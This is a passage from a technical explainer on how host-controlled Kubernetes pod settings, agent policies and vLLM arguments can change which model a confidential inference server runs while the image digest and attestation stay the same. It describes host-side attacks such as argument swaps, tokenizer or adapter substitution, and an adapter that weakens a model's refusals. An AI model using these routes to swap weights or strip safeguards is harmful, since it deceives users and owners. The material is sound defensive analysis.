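# How Kubernetes pod settings supplied by the host can change what a confidential inference server runs

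## From pod specification to running server: what the image digest leaves open

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines. It runs programs in containers, which are isolated processes that each have their own view of the filesystem. The files come from a container image, an archive that packs a program with the libraries it needs. An inference server, which loads a language model's weights and uses them to answer requests, can also run in a container. vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server.

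Confidential computing lets a customer run an inference server on someone else's machine while the processor prevents the machine's administrator from reading the server's memory. The processor can also sign a statement of what it started. A user who wants to know which model the server is running might therefore ask for the image digest, a hash that identifies the server's container image, and compare it with a published value. A match confirms which files the image contains, but not which arguments, environment variables, extra files and helper containers Kubernetes added when it started the server. Those additions can determine which model runs.

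### What the digest covers

An image in a registry, the server that stores images, can be identified by a tag or a digest. A tag such as v1.42.0 is a label that the registry can later move to a different image. A digest is a hash of the image's content, so it always refers to the same image. Kubernetes' *Images* page recommends the digest to anyone who needs the same version on every start, and says that with a digest Kubernetes "runs the same code every time". The digest does guarantee the same files, but it guarantees much less about how they behave when run.

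The image format standardised by the Open Container Initiative (OCI) divides an image into layers and a configuration. Each layer is an archive of files to add, change or delete relative to the layer below. The configuration is a JSON document that includes a default command, default arguments, environment variables, a working directory and a user. It also lists a hash of every layer in order, so, as OCI specifies, its own hash depends on the whole filesystem. A separate document, the manifest, points to exactly one configuration and to the layers. The digest in a pod specification is normally the hash of that manifest, according to ORAS, a project for storing artifacts in registries. Changing one byte in a layer or one word of the default command therefore changes the digest.

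A digest can also identify an index, which lists separate manifests for different processor architectures. One digest then covers several builds, and the node that runs the container selects one of them. Pinning the digest of a single manifest removes that choice.

### Confidential virtual machines and attestation

Ordinary containers share the kernel of the host they run on. Kata Containers, an open-source container runtime, starts containers inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. This protects the host from the containers, but the host's hypervisor can still read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine.

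A confidential virtual machine uses hardware to prevent this. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the mechanism on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines. A separate security processor manages an encryption key for each virtual machine, and the hardware uses that key to encrypt the machine's private memory. A table records which virtual machine owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory, so the hypervisor can't overwrite a page or swap in an old copy. Intel's TDX serves the same purpose. The confidential virtual machine is the guest, and the host is everything outside it that starts and manages the workload: the node's software, the node's operator and the Kubernetes control plane (the central services that run the cluster).

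Encryption alone leaves the more basic question open. A virtual machine with the wrong kernel or a tampered boot image encrypts its memory just as well, as the cloud provider kvant points out in *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026). Remote attestation addresses this. While the host loads the guest's initial memory, AMD's security processor adds each page to a running hash, and when the launch ends it fixes the result as the launch measurement. Software in the guest can later request a signed report, the attestation evidence. According to Johnson and colleagues the report contains three fields that matter here:

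- the launch measurement
- up to 256 bits that the host supplied at launch, which nobody can change afterwards
- up to 512 bits that the guest supplies with its request, typically the hash of a public key, so that the recipient can tie an encrypted connection to this particular guest

Before trusting the guest, a verifier checks that the signature on that evidence traces back to AMD's root certificate and that the measurements match known-good reference values. It releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model, only if both checks pass. Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs Kata on these processors, uses a component called Trustee for this (Red Hat, 2026).

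CCZoo's *Intel® TDX Confidential Containers* documents the Intel version, in which the processor measures the firmware, the guest kernel and the kernel's command line. A further mechanism verifies the guest's root filesystem, which includes the Kata agent, the program that starts containers in the guest at the host's request. These parts are generic, so the same guest image can be used for a database or a chatbot. The measurement is complete before any container starts. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the report alone supports no claim about the containers the host starts afterwards.

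*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) similarly criticizes Confidential Containers for attesting the guest's operating system but not measuring image content or pod specifications. This is a fair description of the base measurement, but it is too broad for a deployment that adds an agent policy (rules that the Kata agent applies to each request from the host) and delivers it through initdata, a launch document whose hash appears in the evidence.

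### An example pod

The smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules is the pod, which *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) defines as a set of processes that are placed together and share namespaces and resources. The pod specification describes the pod's containers and their images, arguments, environment variables and volumes. Confidential Containers runs each pod in its own guest.

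The specification below describes a small chat service. It is an illustration, with invented names and shortened digests.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: chat-server
spec:
  runtimeClassName: kata-cc
  containers:
  - name: vllm
    image: example/vllm@sha256:4f1c...
    args:
    - /models/large
    - --served-model-name=assistant
    - --chat-template=/config/chat.jinja
    volumeMounts:
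    - name: weights
      mountPath: /models
    - name: template
      mountPath: /config
  - name: filter
    image: example/filter@sha256:9b07...
  volumes:
  - name: weights
    persistentVolumeClaim:
      claimName: model-weights
  - name: template
    configMap:
      name: chat-template
```

The runtime class selects the confidential variant of Kata. The first container runs vLLM from an image pinned by digest. Its first argument is a path to the model weights, which are stored on a separate volume because they are large and change on a different schedule from the server's code. The chat template turns a conversation into the single string a model reads. It comes from a ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object that holds configuration text. The second container is a sidecar, a helper that runs beside the main container, and it screens requests before they reach vLLM and answers on the way back.

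This layout has a precedent in Johnson and colleagues' test of their own system, where NVIDIA's Triton, another inference server, ran in an unmodified container next to a sidecar. The sidecar obtained a decryption key through attestation, mounted an encrypted remote store that held the model, and made the files available to Triton. The weights were not part of Triton's image, so the image's digest could not identify them.

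### From the API server to the process

The workload owner writes the pod specification and submits it to the API server, which receives requests to the Kubernetes control plane. The API server may store a different object from the one the owner sent, because admission controllers, plug-ins that inspect new objects, can rewrite them on arrival. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes how a platform team can use one such tool, Kyverno, to insert the runtime class and the initdata that a confidential pod needs, so that developers don't have to. Kulke warns that the control plane "can and will adjust" a user's specification. Anyone who administers the control plane or can install an admission controller can change any field at this stage.

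On the machine that will run the pod, a service called the kubelet reads the pod's specification, looks up the ConfigMaps it refers to, and adds environment variables of its own. For example, the pod in the Kubernetes tutorial *Define a Command and Arguments for a Container* prints values for HOSTNAME and KUBERNETES_PORT, although its file sets neither. An administrator of the machine can replace the kubelet or change what it reads.

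The kubelet then calls containerd, the program that manages containers on the node. According to containerd's *Runtime V2* documentation, containerd retrieves the image's configuration and layers, prepares a filesystem, builds a configuration for the container and passes it to a smaller program called a shim. Other programs can also send requests to containerd through a local socket, and containerd's threat model treats access to that socket as equivalent to root access on the machine. An administrator with that access can bypass Kubernetes.

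The Kata shim is the last host component in the start-up path. It creates one virtual machine for the pod and, in Red Hat's description, dispatches the containers into it. For each container, the shim sends a request to the Kata agent, and a compromised shim can put anything in that request. Johnson and colleagues note that, in their own very similar start-up path, the shim can pass any set of layers with any combination of environment variables and commands.

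The request then enters the guest, where the Kata agent receives it, prepares the container and starts the process. The agent is the first program on the path that the host can't replace without changing what a verifier sees. Every earlier alteration to the request also reaches the agent, whoever made it, so the agent is the natural place to check the request.

The host still supplies the container's settings when the image download moves into the guest. In an ordinary Kata deployment, the host downloads and unpacks the image. Confidential Containers' *Design Overview* describes how a component on the host intercepts that step and hands it to software in the guest, which fetches and unpacks the image. Johnson and colleagues leave the download on the host and have the guest check each layer against a hash as it mounts it. Either method can protect the files, but the instruction to start a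 container still travels from containerd through the shim, both on the host, to the agent in the guest.

Kulke points out that the host can create, delete and update containers in a pod while the pod is running. Johnson and colleagues describe the attack this permits. The host first starts exactly the containers that the verifier expects, so fresh evidence taken at that point shows nothing wrong. Once the verifier has released its secret, the host loads further containers that open the guest to remote control.

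Kubernetes does not allow anyone to change a pod's command and arguments after creating the pod, but the API server enforces this rule, and the API server belongs to the host. The rule restrains ordinary cluster users but does not stop a kubelet or shim from sending arguments that differ from those on record.

### How the pod overrides the image

The Entrypoint and Cmd fields in an image's configuration together form a command line. Entrypoint usually holds the program and Cmd its default arguments. In a pod specification, `command` replaces Entrypoint and `args` replaces Cmd. Setting only `args` keeps the image's program, but setting only `command` discards the image's default arguments as well.

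Suppose the example image has the Entrypoint `vllm serve` and the Cmd `/models/default`. Four pods with the same digest would then start these processes:

| The pod sets | Process in the container |
|---|---|
| neither field | `vllm serve /models/default` |
| `args: ["/models/large"]` | `vllm serve /models/large` |
| `command: ["/bin/sh"]` | `/bin/sh` |
| `command: ["/bin/sh"]`, `args: ["-c", "<script>"]` | `/bin/sh -c "<script>"` |

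In the case shown in the last row, if the image contains a shell, as many do, whoever writes the request can supply any script and vLLM need never start. The digest limits which files are available at the start, but the writer of the request chooses which program among them to run.

The runtime merges the pod's environment variables with the image's instead of discarding the image's set. These variables can also change the server's command line. When an argument contains a reference such as `$(MODEL_PATH)`, Kubernetes substitutes the variable's value, which may come from a ConfigMap or from a Secret, the corresponding object for sensitive values. Someone who edits the ConfigMap before the pod starts can therefore change the model path without editing the `args` field.

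The OCI rules for building a runtime request combine Entrypoint and Cmd into a single list, `process.args`, and put the variables in `process.env`. The guest receives the finished command line and variables, with no record of which parts came from the image and which from the pod.

A little notation shows why the digest stays the same throughout. Write C for the image configuration, L₁ to Lₙ for the layers, P for the pod specification and H for the hash function. Leaving out bookkeeping fields,

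digest = H( H(C), H(L₁), …, H(Lₙ) )

process = merge(C, P)

P appears in the second line but not the first, so it can vary freely while the digest stays fixed, and the process varies with it. Writing the same arguments into the image would instead edit C. OCI treats the configuration as immutable because changing it creates a new image with a new identifier.

Suppose the example pod's weights volume holds a large model and a small one. Here are two argument lists for the vLLM container.

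List A:

```yaml
args:
- /models/large
- --served-model-name=assistant
- --chat-template=/config/chat.jinja
```

List B:

```yaml
args:
- /models/small
- --served-model-name=assistant
- --chat-template=/config/chat.jinja
```

A and B have the same image digest and, in a generic guest, the same launch measurement. The second argument sets the model name the server offers, so a client that asks for "assistant" gets an answer under that name in both cases. A user who compares only the digest and the model name can't tell A from B, though they run entirely different weights.

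### What the host may do, and what has to hold

In an ordinary cluster, the infrastructure provider is trusted. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* instead treats the provider as a potential attacker, along with any software in its infrastructure, including the control plane. CNCF concludes that the guest must treat every pod specification from the control plane as unverified input.

Johnson and colleagues give the most concrete list of what such an attacker can do. The attacker controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system and every service on it. That is enough to

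- add, alter or remove environment variables
- change the command
- change where mounted files come from and where they appear
- reorder an image's layers or slip in extra ones
- ask the guest to run arbitrary commands, or to hand over debugging information
- read, drop and rewrite network traffic

The example assumes that the processor and its firmware work as specified, and that the guest software the processor measured, including the agent, does too. Side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing, are out of scope for Johnson and colleagues. Large models normally run on a GPU, which adds another device. Kulke lists combining confidential processors with confidential GPUs among the open challenges, including whether to attest each device separately or in a chain. The example assumes that this problem has been solved.

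Many of the host's changes are harmless, which makes a check harder to write. A rule that the running pod must match the owner's file word for word would reject the variables that Kubernetes adds to ordinary pods. A useful rule has to allow those variables and still block the change from list A to list B.

### Host operator, workload owner and user

An inference service usually involves three parties that may distrust each other. The host operator runs the machines. The workload owner writes the pod specification and often holds the rights to the weights. The user sends prompts and wants them kept private and answered by the model offered. Edgeless Systems, which makes the confidential-container product Contrast, divides the roles slightly differently, into image provider, workload operator and data owner, but also assumes they may distrust each other. One company can hold two roles. For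 example, a firm that serves its own model on its own hardware is both host operator and workload owner.

The separation matters because different parties can make the same swap. Suppose the owner submits list A and the host operator changes it to list B, perhaps to free some GPUs. This harms both the owner and the user, so the owner has good reason to write a policy that makes the guest refuse the changed request.

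Suppose instead that the owner advertises the large model and submits list B. The host forwards the request unaltered, the agent finds that it matches the owner's policy, and the small model starts. A defence that protects the owner from the host does not protect the user in this case. Johnson and colleagues make the more general point that a bank's customer, or a patient whose doctor uses the service, has to rely on the container's owner unless they can inspect what the owner allowed. They say the end user must verify that the evidence is bound to a policy the user accepts. For the chat service, that means finding the model path in the policy and then establishing which weights are at that path.

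## How a policy inside the guest checks the host's requests

In early releases of Confidential Containers, the agent carried out many of the host's requests without checking them. The project's *Release v0.8.0* (November 2023) lists two such gaps among its known limitations. The software did not measure container metadata such as environment variables, and the Kata agent did not validate mount requests, so a malicious host might be able to mount a shared filesystem into the guest. *Release v0.5.0* (April 2023) lists neither gap and warns only that existing interfaces did not fully support the project's threat model. Both gaps probably existed in April too, covered by that general warning.

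In the example pod, a host could therefore change the variable that held the model path, or substitute its own directory for the weights volume, without changing the attestation evidence.

### Parma: attesting what the agent may do

The same year, Johnson and colleagues published Parma, a defense against the attack in which the host adds containers after the verifier has released its secret. Taking fresh evidence more often doesn't stop this attack, because the host can make its change just after the verifier has read the report.

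Moving the shim into the guest, next to the agent, would stop the provider from tampering with the shim's requests. But it would also stop the provider from managing the containers automatically, which is much of the purpose of a container service.

Parma leaves the shim on the host and restricts what the agent will do for it. The workload owner writes an execution policy that describes every action the agent may take while the guest exists. The evidence includes the policy's hash, so a verifier learns what the guest can do later as well as what it contained at launch. The agent consults the policy before 17 kinds of action, including these:

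| Requested action | What the policy can compare |
|---|---|
| Mount an image layer | The layer's hash, the target path |
| Combine layers into a filesystem | The container's ID, the ordered list of layers, the target path |
| Create a container | ID, command, environment, working directory, mounts |
| Run another process in a container | ID, command, environment, working directory |
| Send a signal to a process | ID, signal, command |
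| Dump stacks or write logs | Nothing, so the policy can only allow or deny |

The argument that this is enough is an induction. Call S₀ the state of the guest at launch, when the processor has measured the software and recorded the policy's hash. Each later state results from one action that the policy allowed. The argument then needs two premises:

- S₀ is safe.
- If a state S is safe and the policy allows action a, then the state after a is safe too.

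Every state the host can put the guest in is therefore safe, no matter how many requests the host sends or in what order. "Safe" here means that the guest preserves the confidentiality and integrity of the data, provided the user accepts the guest software and the policy.

Launch evidence supports the first premise. The second requires the agent to consult the policy before every action that matters, and each rule to block the harmful versions of that action. Johnson and colleagues rely on the careful design of their rules for this. Two vulnerabilities that Kata's maintainers disclosed in August 2026 show that either requirement can fail on its own.

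Instead of restricting the host's requests, the guest could record them all. Microsoft's *Policing a Sandbox* considers a scheme in which the guest adds each request to a hardware register that can be extended after launch. A verifier would replay the sequence and check that it matched the owner's intent before releasing a secret. But some processors have no such register, and the content of the requests depends on the Kubernetes environment in ways that are hard to predict. A policy can fix the properties that must hold, such as a layer's hash, and leave others free, such as the variables in which Kubernetes lists a cluster's services. In slides for FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, Kulke calls a policy a viable mitigation but adds that it is "maybe not fully adequate".

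A Parma policy can also store state between requests. When the agent mounts a device, the rule records the target path, and a later request to mount another device at the same path fails. Edgeless Systems' *Planned features and limitations* says that policy evaluation in Contrast, a later system, isn't stateful, so it can't enforce an order of events or ensure that an event has happened.

The checks reduce performance only slightly. In the Triton test, running in the confidential virtual machine reduced performance by 26%, and enforcing the policy reduced it by about one further percent. Microsoft uses Parma in Confidential Containers on Azure Container Instances, its service for running containers without managing a cluster.

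### Generating the policy

Kata's agent policy works on the same principle, and the rest of this account follows the Kata version. Even for a small pod, a complete policy is long and easy to get wrong when written by hand, so Kata provides a program called genpolicy. According to Kata Containers' *Agent Policy generation tool*, genpolicy reads the owner's Kubernetes YAML file, infers what the owner intends to run, and writes a matching policy.

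The example pod's YAML file sets only `args`, so a policy generator also has to read the image's Entrypoint. In the earlier notation, the generator computes merge(C, P) in advance, on the owner's side, and writes the result into the policy as the only process the agent may start.

According to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, Contrast's command-line tool uses the image and the pod specification to work out which arguments and environment variables to permit. It also reads ConfigMaps and Secrets if the pod specification refers to them and the owner includes them in the input files. The tool records the image digest, and software in the guest later proceeds with an image download only if the digest matches.

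The finished policy has a list of rules and a data section. The rules describe how to compare a request with the data. They are the same for every pod, so a reviewer can study them once and then read only the data for each workload. According to Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service*, the data lists the containers that should appear in the pod and, for each one, the image integrity information, commands, environment variables, storage volumes, mounts and security settings.

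### Binding the policy to the hardware

The policy has to reach the guest through the host, which could replace it on the way. Initdata makes such a replacement detectable. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* defines it as a document in TOML, a simple configuration format:

```toml
version = "0.1.0"
algorithm = "sha256"

[data]
"policy.rego" = '''
(the agent policy)
'''
"aa.toml" = '''
(where to send attestation evidence)
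'''
"cdh.toml" = '''
(where to fetch secrets and how to pull images)
'''
```

The addresses are in the same document as the policy for good reason. If the host could alter them unnoticed, it could direct the guest to a key server of its own. From this document to a working policy there are five steps:

1. The owner compresses the document, encodes it as text and attaches it to the pod specification as an annotation, a free-form field that Kubernetes passes along.
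2. The Kata shim on the host reads the annotation and computes the document's hash.
3. At launch, the processor stores that hash in the host-supplied field of the evidence, called HOSTDATA on AMD SEV-SNP and MRCONFIGID on Intel TDX.
4. Software in the guest hashes the document it received and compares the result with the field. If they differ, the pod fails to start.
5. If they agree, the guest passes the policy to the Kata agent, which applies it to every later request.

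Although the untrusted host computes the hash, it has only two ways to use a different policy, and neither passes both the guest's comparison and the verifier's.

| Document the guest receives | Hash in the hardware field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's | Hash of the owner's document | The guest starts, and the evidence shows the expected hash |
| An altered one | Hash of the owner's document | The guest refuses to start |
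| An altered one | Hash of the altered document | The guest starts, but the evidence shows an unexpected hash |

In the last case, everything inside the guest works normally. The agent enforces the policy the host supplied, and only a verifier who knows the expected hash will notice the problem. A user who sends prompts to the chat server without checking the evidence gets no protection from the policy.

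Some cloud platforms give the guest a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers, and record the hash there instead. The guest's attestation software adds the hash to register 8 after launch. Red Hat's *Configure* shows how to calculate the expected value:

PCR8 = SHA-256( 32 zero bytes ‖ hash of the initdata )

The ‖ sign joins two values end to end. Software in the guest makes this entry after launch, so the verifier also relies on that software to record the right hash.

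### How the agent decides

The policy is written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that evaluates yes-or-no rules against structured data. According to Kata Containers' *Kata Agent Policy*, the agent converts the parameters of each request from the shim to JSON and has OPA evaluate the rules with that request's name. For example, a request to create a container triggers every rule called `CreateContainerRequest`.

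If at least one of those rules returns true, the agent carries out the request. Otherwise, OPA returns the policy's default value for that request type. If the policy has no default, OPA returns an empty answer, which the agent treats as a refusal, so it blocks any request type the author forgot. Kata still recommends writing out the defaults because they make the policy and the logs easier to read.

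The following fragment is a simplified policy for the chat server. It checks only the image and the command line, while the rules genpolicy generates compare many more fields.

```rego
package agent_policy

default CreateContainerRequest := false
default StartContainerRequest := true
default ExecProcessRequest := false

policy_data := {
  "containers": [
    {
      "image": "example/vllm@sha256:4f1c...",
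      "args": [
        "vllm", "serve", "/models/large",
        "--served-model-name=assistant",
        "--chat-template=/config/chat.jinja"
      ]
    },
    {
      "image": "example/filter@sha256:9b07...",
      "args": ["/filter"]
    }
  ]
}

CreateContainerRequest if {
  some c in policy_data.containers
  some s in input.storages
  s.source == c.image
  input.OCI.Process.Args == c.args
}
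```

The last rule succeeds if one entry `c` in the data and one storage item `s` in the request satisfy both comparisons. The fragment also allows every request to start a container, which is harmless here because the host can only start a container that the agent has already allowed it to create. A working policy would need another entry for the pause container, a placeholder that holds the resources the pod's containers share.

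Suppose the shim now asks for the vLLM container with argument list A. Reduced to the relevant fields, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "storages": [{"source": "example/vllm@sha256:4f1c..."}],
  "OCI": {"Process": {"Args": [
    "vllm", "serve", "/models/large",
    "--served-model-name=assistant",
    "--chat-template=/config/chat.jinja"
  ]}}
}
```

OPA checks the request against the vLLM entry. The image and all five parts of the command line match, so the rule returns true and the agent creates the container.

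With list B, the request contains `/models/small` where the policy has `/models/large`. OPA tries the vLLM entry, where the image matches but the command line does not. It then tries the filter entry, where the image differs. No entries remain, so the default of false applies and the agent refuses the request. Both requests had the same image digest, but the path in this one did not match the policy.

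Without its last line, the rule would check only the digest and accept either list. The hand-written sample in *Init-Data* also checks only the digest, so it allows any container whose image has a particular nginx digest, whatever arguments the host adds. The sample is a reasonable illustration of Rego, and Confidential Containers recommends genpolicy for real workloads. But an owner who adapted the sample for the chat server would have no control over which model runs, even with a correct hash in the evidence.

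Even with a full comparison, the fragment doesn't check which files the host has placed at `/models/large`, only that vLLM starts with that path.

### The older SetPolicy route

Before initdata, the owner attached the policy to the pod specification as its own annotation, and the Kata shim sent it to the agent in a SetPolicy request once the guest was running. The agent checked this request too, against the policy already in the guest image. If that policy did not allow SetPolicy, the pod failed to start.

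With this arrangement, the host delivered the policy, and the hardware evidence didn't record which one. A dishonest host could therefore replace the owner's policy with one that allowed everything, and a verifier couldn't detect the change. Confidential Containers' *Release Notes for v0.9.0* (July 2024) say that a policy can block dangerous requests but is "not yet tied to the hardware evidence", and they repeat the 2023 entries on environment variables and mounts.

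Once a policy is in place, it also has to refuse SetPolicy, the request that replaces it. Kata's guide includes a sample policy that blocks added processes but allows every other request, including SetPolicy, so the host could ask the agent to accept a weaker policy. Red Hat's sample in *Configure* delivers the policy through initdata and refuses SetPolicy, so the policy whose hash is in the evidence stays in force.

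### Where the owner generates the policy

The hash proves that the guest received a particular document, but not that the document matches what the owner wanted. An attacker who controls the machine where genpolicy runs can change list A to list B in the YAML file before the tool reads it. The tool then writes a valid policy for the small model, the owner publishes the policy's hash, and every later check succeeds.

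Edgeless Systems therefore warns that policies must be generated in an environment the workload owner trusts, because malicious changes to the YAML files, the policies or the keys might otherwise compromise the whole deployment. The owner's build server may qualify, but the cluster does not, because its control plane belongs to the host.

This limits how much of the work a platform team can automate. Inserting initdata with Kyverno, as CNCF describes, can be safe if the owner has already generated and hashed the document elsewhere. If the owner gets the expected hash by reading it back from the cluster, the host has chosen the value that the verifier will compare with the evidence.

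When Contrast's tool runs, it puts the image digest it finds into the policy. If the YAML file names a tag and the registry has already moved that tag to a malicious image, the policy will require the malicious image. Writing the digest in the YAML file, as the example pod does, avoids this.

Even on a trusted machine, genpolicy has to infer the owner's intentions from a file that was not written as a security policy, and Kata Containers tells users to review the output carefully before using it. The review should include what the policy reveals, because anyone with permission to read pods can read the policy in the pod's initdata annotation. If the owner fills an environment variable from a Kubernetes Secret, the generated policy may contain the secret's value. Encrypting the guest's memory does not protect the copy stored in the control plane.

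### Permissive defaults

If the owner supplies no policy, the guest uses whatever policy the guest image contains. In the setup that Kata's guide describes, the image may contain none, because a default build leaves out the policy code. To include the code, whoever builds the image has to set `AGENT_POLICY=yes`, and the build then adds a default policy that allows every request.

Kata's allow-all default makes some sense because Kata also runs ordinary virtual machines. The host might be able to modify the policy or replace the agent in those machines, so a strict default would add only modest protection and would break useful functions. In a confidential guest, however, an allow-all policy lets the host choose every argument and variable, and the owner may never notice because the pod still works.

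Red Hat changed this default in version 1.11 of OpenShift sandboxed containers, its product built on Kata and Confidential Containers. Red Hat's development ticket, *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments*, calls the earlier allow-all default a significant risk because users could accidentally deploy insecure settings in production. Under the new default, an administrator can't run commands in a confidential container with `oc exec` or read its output with `oc logs`. Red Hat also added a debug mode that developers can turn on with a pod annotation.

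The host can edit annotations too. According to the ticket, the override can be supplied in initdata, where it changes the hash, so a verifier can reject it. This protection also depends on someone checking the evidence.

Red Hat's *Configure* chapter for version 1.12 still warns against using "the default permissive Kata Agent policy" in production. The warning may be left over from before the change, but an owner would do better to supply a policy than to guess which page is right.

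The sample "restrictive" policy in that chapter refuses only four request types: running a process in an existing container, reading a container's output, writing to its input, and replacing the policy. It allows every other type it lists, including `CreateContainerRequest`, without checking the parameters, so the agent would accept either list A or list B. It would also accept a new container that runs a shell script, which undermines the ban on `oc exec`. The same initdata document can point to an optional rule that requires signed images, but an image's signature does not cover the arguments passed to the container.

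No built-in default policy could do much better. Every customer uses the same guest image, so its policy can't contain the path `/models/large`, and the ticket requires that users can still create pods under the default. A default can block request types that few workloads need, but checking what a pod runs requires a policy made for that pod.

### A request type without a check

Even a well-written policy can't block a request that the agent never checks against it. NIST's *CVE-2026-64676 Detail*, published on 7 August 2026, describes such a flaw in Kata. An optional feature called mem-agent, which manages memory inside the guest, added two methods that the host could call. Both lacked the authorization check that should precede every call to the agent, so an untrusted host could use them whatever the policy contained.

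Version 4.0.0 fixes the flaw, which matters in earlier versions only if someone has switched on mem-agent, a feature that is off by default. A host could then force the guest to move memory to swap, evict data aggressively or compact memory, all of which can slow the workload down. NIST says the flaw does not disclose memory or allow code execution. The chat server might answer more slowly, but a host can already cause that by giving the guest less processor time. The host could not have used the flaw to replace list A with list B.

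The cause is more worrying than the damage because the agent had no enforcement point for some actions. The second premise of Parma's induction therefore failed even if every rule was correct. An owner could have set the default to false for both methods without any effect. Reviewing the policy would not have revealed the problem, because the missing check was in the agent's code. The launch measurement covers that code, but a match only confirms which version of the agent is running, and that version may have bugs. Once the flaw is public, a verifier can reject the affected versions by removing their measurements from its list of accepted values.

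Two weeks later, Huber (2026) announced CVE-2026-77176 on behalf of Kata's vulnerability team. In this case the agent did consult the policy, but a fault in the generated rules allowed mounts that the policy should have refused.

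## Arguments that choose the weights and the code

When an agent policy works as intended, vLLM starts only with a command line the owner approved. But many of the strings in that command line name a directory, repository, branch or Python class, and vLLM looks these names up after the agent has checked the command line. Even with an approved command line, vLLM can therefore still load the wrong weights or run code nobody reviewed.

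### From the command line to a loaded model

The newest vLLM release on PyPI, the public Python package registry, is 0.33.0. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* documents the company's own build, and defaults can differ between releases. The default model in that build is Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Red Hat's older *Complete list of vLLM server arguments* lists facebook/opt-125m, a small model from Meta, as the default.

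An owner can end up serving vLLM's built-in default model by accident. If the example pod set only `--served-model-name=assistant` in `args`, that list would replace the image's Cmd, including `/models/default`. vLLM would then receive no model argument, so it would load its built-in default and serve it as "assistant".

Options can also come from a YAML file named with `--config`. According to vLLM's *Server Arguments*, a value on the command line takes precedence over one in the file, and the file takes precedence over the defaults. Suppose the owner runs `vllm serve /models/large --config /config/serve.yaml`, and the file contains this:

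```yaml
model: /models/small
trust-remote-code: true
```

vLLM loads the large model, because the command line names it. But the command line doesn't mention `trust-remote-code`, so the file's value applies, and Python code that comes with the model may now run. Someone who reviewed only the command line would miss this.

Once vLLM has settled its options, it finds and loads the model in roughly five steps:

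1. It checks whether the model argument is a directory that exists in the container. If not, it treats the argument as the name of a repository on the Hugging Face Hub, a website that hosts models, and fetches the files from there or from a local cache.
2. It reads `config.json`, which gives the model's dimensions and names its architecture.
3. It looks up that architecture in its own list of model classes, the Python code that does the model's arithmetic. If it has no class for the architecture, it can fall back on Transformers, Hugging Face's general model library.
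4. It loads the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered tokens a model reads and converts the model's output back into text.
5. It creates the model and fills it with the numbers in the weight files.

The agent has compared only the string that vLLM uses in step 1. Everything after that depends on files.

### Arguments that replace part of the model

A swap doesn't have to involve the whole model, because separate arguments control most of its parts.

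| Argument | What it selects or changes | If the owner leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `--model`, or the first argument after `serve` | The directory or repository that supplies the other parts | vLLM's built-in default model |
| `--revision` | The version of the hub repository | The default version |
| `--code-revision` | The version of the Python code that comes with the model | The default version |
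| `--tokenizer`, `--tokenizer-revision` | The tokenizer and its version | The model's own tokenizer |
| `--hf-config-path` | The source of the configuration | The model's own `config.json` |
| `--hf-overrides` | Individual configuration values | No changes |
| `--load-format` | How vLLM reads the weights, or whether it reads them | `auto` |
| `--lora-modules` | Adapters added to the model | No adapters |

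Each revision argument accepts a branch, a tag or a commit id. A branch moves whenever someone uploads a new version, and a repository's owner can move a tag. A commit id identifies one fixed state of the repository.

A different tokenizer can change the answers without changing the weights, so a hash of the weight files would still match. For example, if someone swaps the vocabulary entries for "yes" and "no", the server prints "no" when the model picks the token it learned as "yes". The tokenizer can also change the output by supplying the chat template if the owner hasn't set one.

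`--hf-overrides` applies a set of values to the configuration after vLLM reads it. A verifier could therefore check `config.json` against the hash the owner published while the server used different values. An override can also change the architecture name, which can make vLLM run the same weights through a different model class. `--model-impl` also changes the code that uses the weights, by choosing between vLLM's implementation of a model and the one in Transformers.

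Setting `--load-format` to `dummy` fills the model with random weights. Developers use it to measure speed without a real model. The server starts normally and accepts requests under the model's usual name, but returns nonsense. A host could sabotage a service this way, but most users would soon notice.

With the default value, `auto`, vLLM first looks for weights in the safetensors format and falls back on PyTorch's older format if it finds none, according to Red Hat. If the owner's directory contains only the older format, an attacker who can add files to it may be able to make vLLM load other weights by adding a safetensors file, without altering the originals.

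LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method of changing a model's behaviour with a small extra file, called an adapter. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. The adapter contains a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and k columns, where r is small, and the server computes with

W′ = W + s·BA

where s is a scaling factor. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers for this matrix and W has 16,777,216, so the adapter is less than 1% of the size. Yet fine-tuning with an adapter this small can change a model's tone, or weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The base model's files stay as they were, so a check of those files would not reveal the adapter. vLLM can also load adapters while it is running, if an environment variable allows it.

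### The name the API returns

The `model` field in a reply contains whatever the owner, or a host with an unrestricted agent, wrote in `--served-model-name`, so a client can't rely on it to tell which model answered. If the argument lists several names, vLLM accepts requests under all of them and puts the first one in every reply. The server's monitoring metrics also use the first name, so an operator can't rely on a dashboard to identify the model either.

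A user who sees worse answers may suspect a change from list A to list B, but nothing in the answers confirms it.

Removing `--served-model-name` helps only slightly. vLLM then uses the model argument as the name, so the replies would give the name as `/models/large`. This would expose the change from list A to list B, but a host could still put the small model's files in the directory `/models/large` and get the same replies as an honest host.

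Adapters make the name even less informative. vLLM gives each adapter a name of its own, and a client selects the adapter by asking for that name. The owner could rename the base model and call an adapter "assistant":

```yaml
args:
- /models/large
- --served-model-name=base
- --enable-lora
- --lora-modules
- assistant=/adapters/tuned
```

Clients that had been using "assistant" would now get the altered model without changing anything in their requests.

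### Code that comes with the model

For well-known architectures, vLLM's own code is enough. But a new model may need code that neither vLLM nor Transformers contains yet, so its publisher can put Python files next to the weights. The `auto_map` field in `config.json` says which files to use:

```json
{
  "model_type": "large",
  "architectures": ["LargeForCausalLM"],
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_large.LargeConfig",
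    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_large.LargeForCausalLM"
  }
}
```

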